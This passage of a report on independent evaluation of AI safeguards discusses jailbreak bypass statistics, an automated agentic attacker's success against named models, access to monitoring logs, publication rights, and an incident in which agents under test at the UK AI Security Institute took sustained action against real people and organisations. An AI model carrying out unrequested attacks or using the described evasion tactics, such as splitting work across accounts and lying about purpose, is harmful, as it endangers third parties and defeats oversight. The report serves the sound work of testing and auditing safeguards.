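Suppose, as an illustration, that an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help and the safeguards stop them all. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of stopping all 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.01. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the success rate of such attempts is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer:

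| Independent attempts, all stopped | 95 percent upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. An attacker looks for a weakness and keeps using whatever works, rather than picking prompts at random. In FAR.AI's tests, about 6 percent of the random templates were universal bypasses for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of those the red-teamer designed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were under 2 percent and 46 percent. An evaluator who had tested only random templates would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do.

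None of the 1,000 random templates was a universal bypass for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3 percent. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so even a rate that low could leave about 300,000 universal bypasses. The real number may well be zero, especially since the expert's 500 templates also failed, but a random sample of 1,000 is too small to establish that.

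Readers also can't use the formula to conclude from the Fable 5 bounty that fewer than 3 in 100,000 attempts would succeed, because the attempts were not independent. Participants averaged 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. The number of different approaches and the participants' skill would be more informative than the number of attempts. The same is true of the thousands of test scenarios behind an AIUC-1 certificate.

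FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal bypass in any subject area, although the AI Security Institute's experts had found one for cyber queries. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness between the two tests, but the tests also used different methods. FAR.AI wrote its prompts in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model's answers, because these cost much more to run. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Either result alone would give a buyer a very incomplete picture of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

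### Testing agents rather than chatbots

FAR.AI sent the models chat messages and scored their replies. It did not give them a terminal or let them work through a long task. Its results are good evidence about whether a model will explain an attack, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent will carry one out in small steps.

The closest published test of agents is one of Anthropic's own. An automated attacker spent up to 400 turns trying to get a model to perform offensive tasks, and could go back and retry whenever a safeguard blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded in 5.4 percent of cases against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a successful bypass on more complex and realistic tasks.

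The figure for Opus 4.8 deserved more attention, because Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable's classifiers block a request. It also passed FAR.AI's chat test with no universal bypasses. Some of the tasks may have been ones Anthropic does not try to block on Opus. Still, the contrast suggests that a good result in a chat test may not carry over to an agent that can keep trying.

Research on outsiders' attacks against agents has a similar gap. Truong-Le and colleagues paired attacks with safeguards and found direct tests for only 42 percent of the pairs. Even in the tested pairs, few safeguards earned the top rating, which meant the attack had little chance of success.

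A better test for misuse would copy the 2025 espionage campaign. Testers would use several ordinary customer accounts to try to break into a simulated company network while the developer's safeguards were running. They could divide the work among sessions and accounts and lie about its purpose. The evaluator would record how far they got, when the first alarm went off, and when someone at the developer stopped them. A second team doing an authorised penetration test on the same network would show how often the safeguards stop honest customers.

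### Access to logs and unpublished evidence

An evaluator with an ordinary account can see whether the model answers, but not whether an attack that got through raised an alarm or whether an employee reviewed the alarm and dismissed it. To test monitoring, the evaluator needs the developer's logs from the test period, including alarms that nobody acted on.

Government testers may get more of this access than others. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff. It will also give them new safeguards to test after a significant bypass. The announcement includes no similar promise to private evaluators, who would need to negotiate their own terms.

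A review published by the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026 shows how much unpublished evidence can matter. It covered the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about models that might cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative, rather than through misuse. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

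Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The same could easily happen with cyber misuse, where a developer has good reasons to keep details of missed attacks secret. METR's review partly solves this problem, because METR could publish its judgment without the examples. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR did not build the monitoring.

### The right to publish

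An evaluator should not publish a working bypass before the developer has fixed it, but it should still report the result and delay or leave out the details. FAR.AI published the number of bypasses for each named model and gave the full transcripts only to the affected companies. By contrast, The Star reports that The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of a system that the institute's testers had tricked into giving a recipe for a lethal mixture. That may have been prudent at the time, but it means customers cannot tell which product had the weakness.

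Before testing begins, the contract should settle what the evaluator may publish. A reasonable contract would let the developer ask for a short delay and the removal of dangerous details, but let the evaluator publish the scope, the hours spent testing, the number of successes and whether the repair worked. Without that right, developers can publish only the good results, and the public record will make safeguards look stronger than they are.

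### Qualified staff and safe places to test

Testing powerful agents can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, as it does to measure abilities. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute tested whether the model would launch attacks it had not been asked to make. For that test, it used a language model to simulate the whole environment, so no command reached a real computer. A simulation is much safer but may be less realistic, and a model that notices the simulation may behave differently.

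Few organisations have the staff to test cyber safeguards. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of that market and faced "numerous barriers". The count also covers every kind of AI assurance, and a firm that can check a hiring tool for bias may have nobody who can break into a network.

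The government expects the market to grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Developers need testers much sooner, because they release new models every few months. The White House accord calls for outside auditors without defining who is qualified, and the EU's Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The shortage of evaluators therefore makes it easier for developers to choose a weak one or go without.
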